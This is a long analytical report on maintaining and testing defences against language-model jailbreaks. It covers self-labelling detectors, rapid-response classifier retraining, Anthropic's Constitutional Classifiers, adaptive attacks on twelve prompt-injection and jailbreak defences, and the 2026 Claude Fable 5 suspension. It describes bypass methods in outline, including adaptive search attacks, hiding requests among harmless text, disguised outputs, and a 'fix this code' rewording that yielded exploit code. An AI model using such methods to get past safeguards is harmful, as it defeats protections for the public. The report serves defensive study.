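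Most of the jailbreaks simulate what people might have used. Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten a day, 3,000 in total. Half the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured prompts that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. About 900 more jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after Piet's team checked the labels by hand and removed many unsuitable prompts. The team attached a different forbidden request to almost every jailbreak so that a detector couldn't rely on memorising the requests.

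The team first trained a detector on one month of data labelled by people and did not update it afterwards. The detector was a small language model adapted to sort prompts into jailbreaks and harmless requests. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, it missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Its confidence in its correct answers also fell, but slowly.

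Because the change was slow, the team could use self-labelling, with no human labelling after the first month. Each week, the current detector classified that week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests. The team treated these labels as correct, added the prompts to the training data and trained a new detector on everything collected so far. The new detector then classified the following week's prompts.

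Self-labelling can work when new attacks overlap with old ones. If a jailbreak circulates in a slightly altered form, the detector still recognises it, perhaps with less confidence, and adds the altered text to its training data. The next detector is trained on that text, so it is better prepared for further changes. If the changes are small enough, the detector can keep up with them for months without human labelling.

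On this dataset, the method did as well as having people label every prompt every week:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed when 1% of harmless requests are flagged | Jailbreaks missed when 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

This strong result depended on starting with a month of human labels. With only one week, self-labelling missed 2.7 per cent of jailbreaks with 0.3 per cent of harmless requests flagged, compared with 0.2 per cent missed when humans supplied new labels every week. Self-labelling also did worse when the detector was retrained less often. With retraining every two months, it did no better than leaving the detector unchanged, and slightly worse at the looser setting, where 1 per cent of harmless requests were flagged.

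Self-labelling also cannot correct a confident mistake. If the detector misses an attack, the attack enters the training data labelled as a harmless request, and the next detector learns to let it through. A few missed attacks matter little, but the problem is much more serious when a new method gets past the detector almost every time.

Piet and colleagues also tested two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were not in the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the self-labelling detector caught only 10 per cent of one kind and 14 per cent of the other. It had reached 99.7 per cent on attacks that changed gradually, so its average performance did not reveal this failure.

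The team built a separate monitor for such cases that tests what a prompt does, not whether it resembles known jailbreaks. The monitor looks for conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer and separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it. It then combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other forbidden requests and runs them on a small model. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor flags the text as a jailbreak.

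The monitor needs no labelled examples, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. It caught 51 per cent of the harmful attacks of one unfamiliar kind and 79 per cent of the other, roughly five times as many as the self-labelling detector. On the main dataset it did worse than that detector, missing 4.1 per cent of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers while flagging 1 per cent of harmless requests. It is also unsuited to narrow jailbreaks, because it tests a text with ten other forbidden requests, and a narrow jailbreak unlocks only one. It acts only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so it can stop later uses of a jailbreak but not the first.

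Each of the two systems can catch some attacks that the other misses. Of the jailbreaks that the self-labelling detector missed, 57 per cent produced a harmful answer, and the monitor could catch three quarters of those. But the monitor also produces false positives, so automatically retraining a detector on its findings is risky. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor instead to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the training data.

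The dataset probably makes self-labelling look easier than it would be in practice. Most of its jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 texts, so many "new" examples differ from earlier ones mainly in the forbidden request. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, much of the later change in the simulated data comes from existing prompts becoming more or less popular, and few of the prompts are new. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor design prompts to get past it, and they leave out attacks spread over several messages.

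Another difficulty is that jailbreaks are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in the dataset, where they make up about a sixth of the examples. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a jailbreak, and a detector catches 99.7 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 997 jailbreaks and wrongly flag 999 harmless conversations, so about half of its new "jailbreak" examples would be wrong. In the team's dataset, the same error rates would produce only about 20 wrong jailbreak labels alongside nearly 3,900 right ones. A provider could use only the most confident labels, but would then lose many of the unfamiliar examples the detector most needs to learn from.

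### Updating a defence from a few examples

If a detector can't recognise a new kind of attack, somebody can give it an example. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that providers stop relying on a defence that resists every attack, and instead watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly. They tested how much a defence could learn from very few examples.

The experiments used six kinds of attack on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. A classifier checked each prompt before the model received it. The researchers took as little as one successful example of each kind of attack and had a language model write variations aimed at other forbidden requests, with 1,000 attempts per kind. They compared five ways of using this material, and the best was to retrain the classifier on the examples, the variations and a set of harmless requests.

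After the classifier was retrained on one example of each kind of attack, the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6 per cent. The researchers also tested altered versions, to imitate attackers who adjust a method after a provider blocks it, and the success rate of those fell by 93.6 per cent. The retrained classifier let through an average of 1.3 per cent of attacks when its training included the generated variations, and about 12 per cent when it didn't. The number of harmless requests refused rose only slightly.

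These results show that a provider may need only a little information about a new attack to block most of its close relatives. They don't show that the provider will get that information in time, because the researchers supplied the examples. The experiments also assume that a person or an automated system can recognise a jailbroken answer after the user has received it. According to Peng and colleagues, the provider must notice the jailbreak before criminals make much use of it and must update its system quickly. Each failure must also do little harm, since a fix comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster. They add that attackers who know how the system updates itself might design attacks to exploit the update process.

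*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach used on real customer traffic at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Sangfor sells a classifier that screens what customers' AI systems receive and produce. When its security team confirms a new threat, software generates about 4,000 training examples, checks them, retrains the classifier and tests the result. The update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Doing the same job by hand took 40 to 90 hours.

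From April to June 2026, 15 new threats got past Sangfor's classifier and required updates, and the system dealt with 14 of them. The paper examines six of the threats in detail. Three were new jailbreak methods, and three were harmful subjects the classifier had never learned, such as help with illegal gambling. After the updates, the classifier's F1 score, which falls when it misses threats or blocks harmless requests, was at least 96 out of 100 on each of the six. On one subject, a form of political misinformation, the score had started at 22. The classifier also kept its performance on earlier threats because every update retrained it on all the examples collected so far.

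Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so an outside test would make these figures more convincing. Still, the system worked on live traffic, whereas the earlier experiments used simulated attacks. The one threat that defeated the system used a language in which the generating models were weak, so they couldn't write good variations, and the security team had to take over after two failed attempts. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the results provide no evidence about attacks spread over a long conversation.

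### Who notices the first example

Sangfor's system needs at least 30 examples of a new threat before it can start. The security team collects examples of new jailbreak methods by hand from customers' reports, its own test attacks, research papers and online forums because, according to Ming and colleagues, these methods vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable. The team learns about new harmful subjects mostly from customer complaints. A bank, for example, reported that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling.

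The company uses software to look for subjects nobody has reported. It searches for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data and groups similar ones together. Because unusual conversations aren't necessarily harmful, the security team reviews each group when it reaches 30 conversations and decides whether it is a new threat, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise.

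Fully automatic retraining triggers can fail without anyone knowing. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. On two of the three new harmful subjects, the prompts looked ordinary, so AdaptiveGuard never retrained, and it scored only 19 out of 100 on one of them. An operator who watched only the alarms would have been unable to distinguish this failure from a period without attacks.

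Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tried to improve such triggers by looking at a series of attacks together. Their system asks whether any known source could explain the recent prompts, where a source is one attack method used against one model. For each known source *k*, it calculates a p-value for each new prompt *x*, written *p*ₖ(*x*). This is roughly the share of known attacks from that source that are at least as untypical of it as the new prompt. A value of 0.5 is unremarkable, while 0.01 suggests that the prompt came from somewhere else. The system then calculates:

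evidence of a new source = the smallest value, over all known sources *k*, of the average of −log *p*ₖ(*x*) over the last ten prompts

Prompts that fit a source badly have small p-values and therefore large values of −log *p*. The system uses the smallest average because a good match with a single known source is enough to explain the prompts. It raises an alarm only if that average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. It can then send every later prompt in the series to stricter review.

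This version detected 46 per cent of new sources. Another version, which uses evidence from the whole series, detected 65 per cent, but old evidence can keep affecting its decisions after the attacker changes methods. Adding either version to existing detectors helped, catching another 7 to 10 per cent of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. However, the method starts from a series of attack prompts and needs about a dozen from the new source to make a clear decision. A provider would first have to pick those prompts out of its ordinary traffic, and a single new attack among thousands of harmless requests would give the system little evidence.

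Some systems avoid the problem by learning from other people's discoveries. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a detector that updates itself "without human intervention" at an interval its operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. It takes examples from published jailbreak datasets and summarises new research papers about attacks. It therefore still depends on researchers to find, collect and publish the attacks. The detector would learn nothing from an attack that criminals kept to themselves, as the Discord users tried to do in 2023.

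Self-labelling therefore removes much of the routine work of keeping a detector up to date, but new kinds of attack still have to be noticed. Software can do part of that too. Piet and colleagues' monitor caught between half and four fifths of the harmful attacks of two unfamiliar kinds, with no human labels. Somebody still has to investigate what it flags, and the attacks it misses remain hidden unless a customer, researcher or reviewer finds them.

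Human confirmation also protects the updating process. If a system retrains on whatever it flags as unusual, an attacker could send it misleading examples and train it to block harmless requests or allow harmful ones. Ming and colleagues say they require a person to confirm each new threat partly for this reason, although it slows the system down. The two hours of human work per update are a small burden compared with the harm of retraining on bad data.

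People don't necessarily notice new attacks quickly, though. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours are measured from when its security team starts work on a threat, so they exclude the time the attack was already getting through. If a customer takes three weeks to report a problem, cutting the update time from 90 hours to 16 shortens total exposure by only about 12 per cent.

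## How long a new defence lasts

Reported figures for how long a defence lasted often differ because they measure different periods. Some run from a model's release until somebody claims to have bypassed its safeguards, while others run until a tester confirms a universal jailbreak. Sangfor's figure of 16 to 24 hours covers only the time taken for the repair.

### Three clocks

The first claimed bypass usually comes very soon after release. A day after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two security companies, SPLX and NeuralTrust, wrote that they had manipulated it into producing harmful output, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). Such claims are weak evidence of how well a product is protected. Some of SPLX's criticism concerned the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer normally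 adds. A single harmful answer may also come from a narrow jailbreak, and companies that sell security gain publicity from a quick result. A claim can still have serious consequences. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US government order over a reported bypass, which the company called "narrow, non-universal" in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

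The time from release to the first confirmed universal jailbreak is more informative, but measuring it requires someone to choose a set of forbidden requests and check the answers. Anthropic did this in a public challenge that opened on 3 February 2025, and a participant found a universal jailbreak on the sixth or seventh day. Testers can also find one before release, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.6. Calendar time is different from working time. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which could have filled one long day or been spread over several weeks.

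According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. Davies said in 2025 that his team had found and reported attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers and had worked with the companies to fix them. Neither source gives the number of days from report to repair.

It can also be hard to tell when a repair is complete, as with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. An old attack may work again on a later model, so OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

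### From written rules to classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually detailed public record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about which kinds of content to allow or block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The list of permitted subjects matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones would block too many harmless requests.

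The team used language models to turn these rules into training data. A model without the usual training to refuse wrote requests covering every category, then answered them. Another model removed any accidental refusals. Software then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, while an automated red-teamer produced new attacks. The team added harmless requests from outside contractors to reduce false positives.

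Two classifiers were trained on this data. One read the user's request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

Anthropic can therefore respond to a new threat without waiting to collect thousands of real attacks. It can change the rules and generate new examples, but somebody still has to recognise the threat first.

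### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company invited 405 people to a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and 183 actively took part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

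Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying to jailbreak the guarded model, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, or to more than six with a similar level of detail. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found a mistake in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The classifier had worked, but outside a test, an attacker could still have used the extra text.

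The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, in which 86 per cent succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The evidence for this version was weaker than for the prototype because it came from automated tests rather than months of human testing.

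The public challenge in February 2025 used human attackers again. For a week, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 interactions.

Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that only one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A second came close, but had to supply parts of one answer and change the jailbreak substantially for some of the other questions. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

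The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer contained enough harmful detail, while a real attacker without expertise might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed any weakness it found. The five-day figure is therefore how long the classifiers lasted without these responses.

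### The 2026 version

Further testing found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. The output classifier did not receive the question, so it sometimes could not detect the harm.

These attacks also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of questions correctly on the science test GPQA Diamond without them, but 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. An attacker would therefore often get worse answers, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that lowers accuracy less.

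In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request. This was safer but used 50 per cent more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. The smaller classifier can be allowed many false positives because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

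In the final design, the first screen is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activations that the main model produces anyway. It costs almost nothing to run. If the probe's score is high enough, an external classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the external classifier works well partly because they tend to make different mistakes. Two external classifiers gave the same result more often, so combining them helped less.

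The team tested each stage with paid red-teamers:

| System | Computing cost (previous design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
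| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got answers to all eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as a high-risk flaw if it did so for more than five. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the previous design, after an average of 27 hours of work by their own estimates. They found one for the exchange classifier after 100 hours. They found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but they did find one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours.

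The final system saves a great deal of computing. Anthropic says it adds about 1 per cent when guarding Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one query in 2,000, was measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. But the previous design in the table refused only 0.073 per cent, so the drop from that design is about a third.

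The improvement in security is less certain than the saving, because red-teamers found so few flaws in any version. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none at that rate. Chance could even more easily explain the difference between the final system and the two-stage version. The reduction is plausible, especially because the new design addresses known weaknesses, but one flaw is too few for a precise comparison.

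The results for the two-stage version also depended on who tested it. According to a conference abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, no attack on it got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions in more than 560,000 attempts by paid participants. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

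### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The 12 defences used four main approaches. Some added protective instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some used separate detectors, and the rest looked for signs of an attack by running a test that was meant to be hidden from the attacker. Two of the defences targeted jailbreaks, and the other ten mainly targeted prompt injection.

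The researchers attacked many of the defences with an automated search. A language model proposed an attack, received feedback on the result and wrote a better one, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with a fixed, publicly available attack on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate is the share of test scenarios in which the attack worked. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the model could still complete.

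| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence.

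The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent, which rose to 96 per cent under the adaptive search. Attacks on the two jailbreak defences succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers. They also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ and Data Sentinel, although Data Sentinel had originally missed almost no attacks.

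In one set of experiments with MELON on an open-weight Llama model, the search's success rate across scenarios rose from 76 per cent without information about how the defence worked to 95 per cent with full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It covered five of the prompt-injection defences and ten models, and participants beat every scenario. They collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that allowed a direct comparison with the automated search, which succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

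This comparison favours the human group, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and only one of them had to succeed, while the search had one run. The best person who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75 per cent of them, only slightly more than the search, and two others who attempted them all did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. For example, when GPT-5 Mini used Prompt Sandwiching, at most 0.3 per cent of submissions worked.

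The experiments give good evidence that these 12 defences could not stop a determined attacker. They are much weaker evidence of how long a defence would last in a deployed product, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and often let the search use information that a provider could hide, such as a detector's confidence score. They also did not face account bans. The 12 defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers.

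### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

A test with fixed attacks measures a defence's average failure rate over a list compiled in advance, but a real attacker can ignore most of that list. If a new defence stops 99 of 100 known attacks, its published attack success rate is 1 per cent. An attacker who discovers the remaining attack can use it every time, and may succeed on almost every request.

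The list is also likely to contain the attacks the defence handles best, because developers often train a defence on published attacks and then test it on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence can then score well by fitting too closely to a small collection of examples. Retraining on new attacks, as Sangfor does, keeps the collection current, but developers still don't know what attackers will try after the next update.

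Sometimes a defence seems effective only because the model has already learned to resist the old attacks. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so a developer could have added a useless filter and reported an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive search succeeded against the same unprotected model in 75 per cent of scenarios.

OpenAI now reports both kinds of test. Its fixed tests for GPT-6 Astra use prompts from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this made older models likely to do badly, so the comparison makes Astra's progress look larger than it would on a neutral set of prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check whether Astra had learned to resist only the attackers used in its training.

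OpenAI's adaptive test is harder. Attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts they are allowed. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement than its score on the fixed prompts. But both tests leave out the production classifiers, so they don't show how long the complete system would last.

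### What "no universal jailbreak found" shows

When testers find no universal jailbreak, the most useful figure to ask for is how long they looked. The reasoning behind FAR.AI's limit for 1,000 failed attacks also works for hours of testing. If testers discover jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, independently of each other, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is:

P(none found) = e^(−*λT*)

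This chance falls to 5 per cent when *λT* is about 3, so after *T* hours without a discovery, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*. If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, the rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of outside effort would produce about 30 universal jailbreaks.

The figure of 30 is an upper limit. The true rate might be much lower, or the defence might have no universal jailbreak at all, but 1,000 hours of testing is too little to establish either. To lower the limit to one jailbreak per 10,000 outside hours, testers would need about 30,000 hours without finding any.

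Anthropic's final 2026 system went 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of about 1.7 per 1,000 hours. The first bounty went an estimated 4,720 hours without one, which gives an upper bound of about 0.6 per 1,000. At that rate, the 3,700 hours of the public challenge would have produced about two, and participants found one, or two with the borderline case. The bounty's result is therefore compatible with the jailbreak found a few weeks later, even before allowing for differences between the systems.

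The rate may rise after release. Outside attackers may be more skilled than the testers, and they can share partial successes and build on each other's work. The public challenge offers some evidence of a rising rate, because all four successes came in the last two of its seven days. The chance of this would be less than 1 per cent if participants had been equally likely to succeed on each day. They probably needed several days to learn how the classifiers behaved. Anthropic also announced cash prizes only on the third day, which may have increased motivation.

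A new method can suddenly raise the rate. On 17 February 2026, UK AISI announced a fully automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which it believes was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Human red-teamers had managed only one fully successful attack on that defence in about 3,700 hours. Once software can search for attacks, the hours people previously spent are a poor guide to how long the defence will last.

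Total hours also don't show how the time was divided among testers. The only universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. Ten people who each work for 100 hours might find such an attack, while 1,000 people who each work for one hour might not get far enough. Participants in the public challenge averaged only about 11 hours. Computer time is even harder to compare with testers' hours. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but UK AISI's experts still found some within hours.

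The rate may instead fall after release. Testers tend to find the easiest weaknesses first, and every repair removes some of them. Many outside attackers will be less skilled than paid red-teamers, or will spend their time repeating attempts that have already failed. They also lack the automated grader that participants in the challenge used to confirm when they had succeeded. A provider that reviews its alarms can ban attackers before they have learned much.

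Repairs also complicate the calculation, because testing applies to a particular version. If a provider changes its classifiers to stop one attack, the change may create a new weakness or block more harmless requests. The hours spent testing the old version are still useful evidence, but the provider can't simply add them to the hours spent testing the new one.

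## How serious a bypass is: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The time or money it takes to find a jailbreak doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak can do. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether one bypass of Claude Fable 5 was a threat to national security or an ordinary request to fix faulty code. They had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

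### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied to a model, after the company doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch.

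Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's teams. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* gives a figure of 1,000 hours. Both report that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

Testers did find lesser jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's model card for Fable 5. According to the card, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. This result is compatible with Anthropic's statement, because a jailbreak can work over many steps and still unlock only a few kinds of request.

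Soon after the release, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, posted on X that Fable 5 had been "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and had not disabled the separate classifiers. It added that some of the answers contained only public information and that the others didn't come from Fable 5. The latter is plausible because Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

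Pliny and Anthropic were partly talking about different layers of defence. If Anthropic is right, Pliny got past the model's trained refusals, which some tests would count as a jailbreak, but not past the safeguards of the product as a whole.

The report that led to the suspension came from researchers at Amazon. CNAS writes that US officials also heard of jailbreaks by several other companies, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. On Friday 12 June the department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had never before used export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

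Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. Anthropic privately sent her the research paper and asked for her opinion. According to The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, she said Anthropic was not paying her.

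Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the experiment. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

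Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. People who defend software find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argues that removing a model's ability to help with this would make it worse at repairing code. She also points out that foreign and open-weight models have similar abilities, and that US export controls can't reach them.

Anthropic's account of the same work sounds more serious. According to the company, the technique led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two descriptions may well refer to the same material. A good test of a security fix often tries the attack that the fix should stop, so a script written to check the fix can also help an attacker break into a program that doesn't have it.

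Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5.

These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do elsewhere. Anthropic describes the flaws as minor and relatively simple, so many models could find them. Testing whether "fix this code" would also unlock Fable 5's special abilities would require code with flaws that other models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but the tests it describes only repeat the findings in the report.

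### The case for and against the suspension

The government has published much less about its reasons. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. The administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too.

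This concern was reasonable given how little anyone knew at the time. Anthropic had described the underlying model as exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands, and the bypass appeared within three days of release. If the technique had worked on harder targets, waiting for a full analysis would have given attackers time to use it.

But the officials' reported argument shows only that adversaries could repeat the bypass. For the bypass to be serious, they would also have to gain something from it. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong reply on this point, at least for the vulnerabilities in the report. The company also objected that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law.

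Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to restore access. They argued that models like Fable 5 were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the reported results. The letter is evidence of how defenders saw the model, but it is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

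Politics may also have played a part. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who said some AI exports might warrant restriction, questioned whether the decision rested on security concerns, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Axios, as quoted by Willison, cited an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking who suggested that the dispute might end if the company changed its attitude. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of a motive, but the government had published no technical reasons for outsiders to compare it with.

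### The safety margin

Whether the Amazon technique counts as a serious jailbreak depends partly on what Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
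| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, installing patches | Allow, although some blocks will occur by mistake |

Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a precaution. This safety margin consists mostly of requests in the low-risk category, plus some benign ones.

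Suppose a classifier rates how dangerous each request looks from 0 to 100, and gives requests for real help with an attack a rating of 60 or more. If the classifier blocks everything rated 60 or above, an attacker can get a request rated 65 through by rewording it to lower its rating by 10 points. If the classifier blocks everything rated 30 or above, a 10-point reduction works only on requests rated between 30 and 40, which are probably harmless. The attacker would have to lower the harmful request's rating by more than 35 points. But this lower threshold also blocks honest users' requests rated between 30 and 60.

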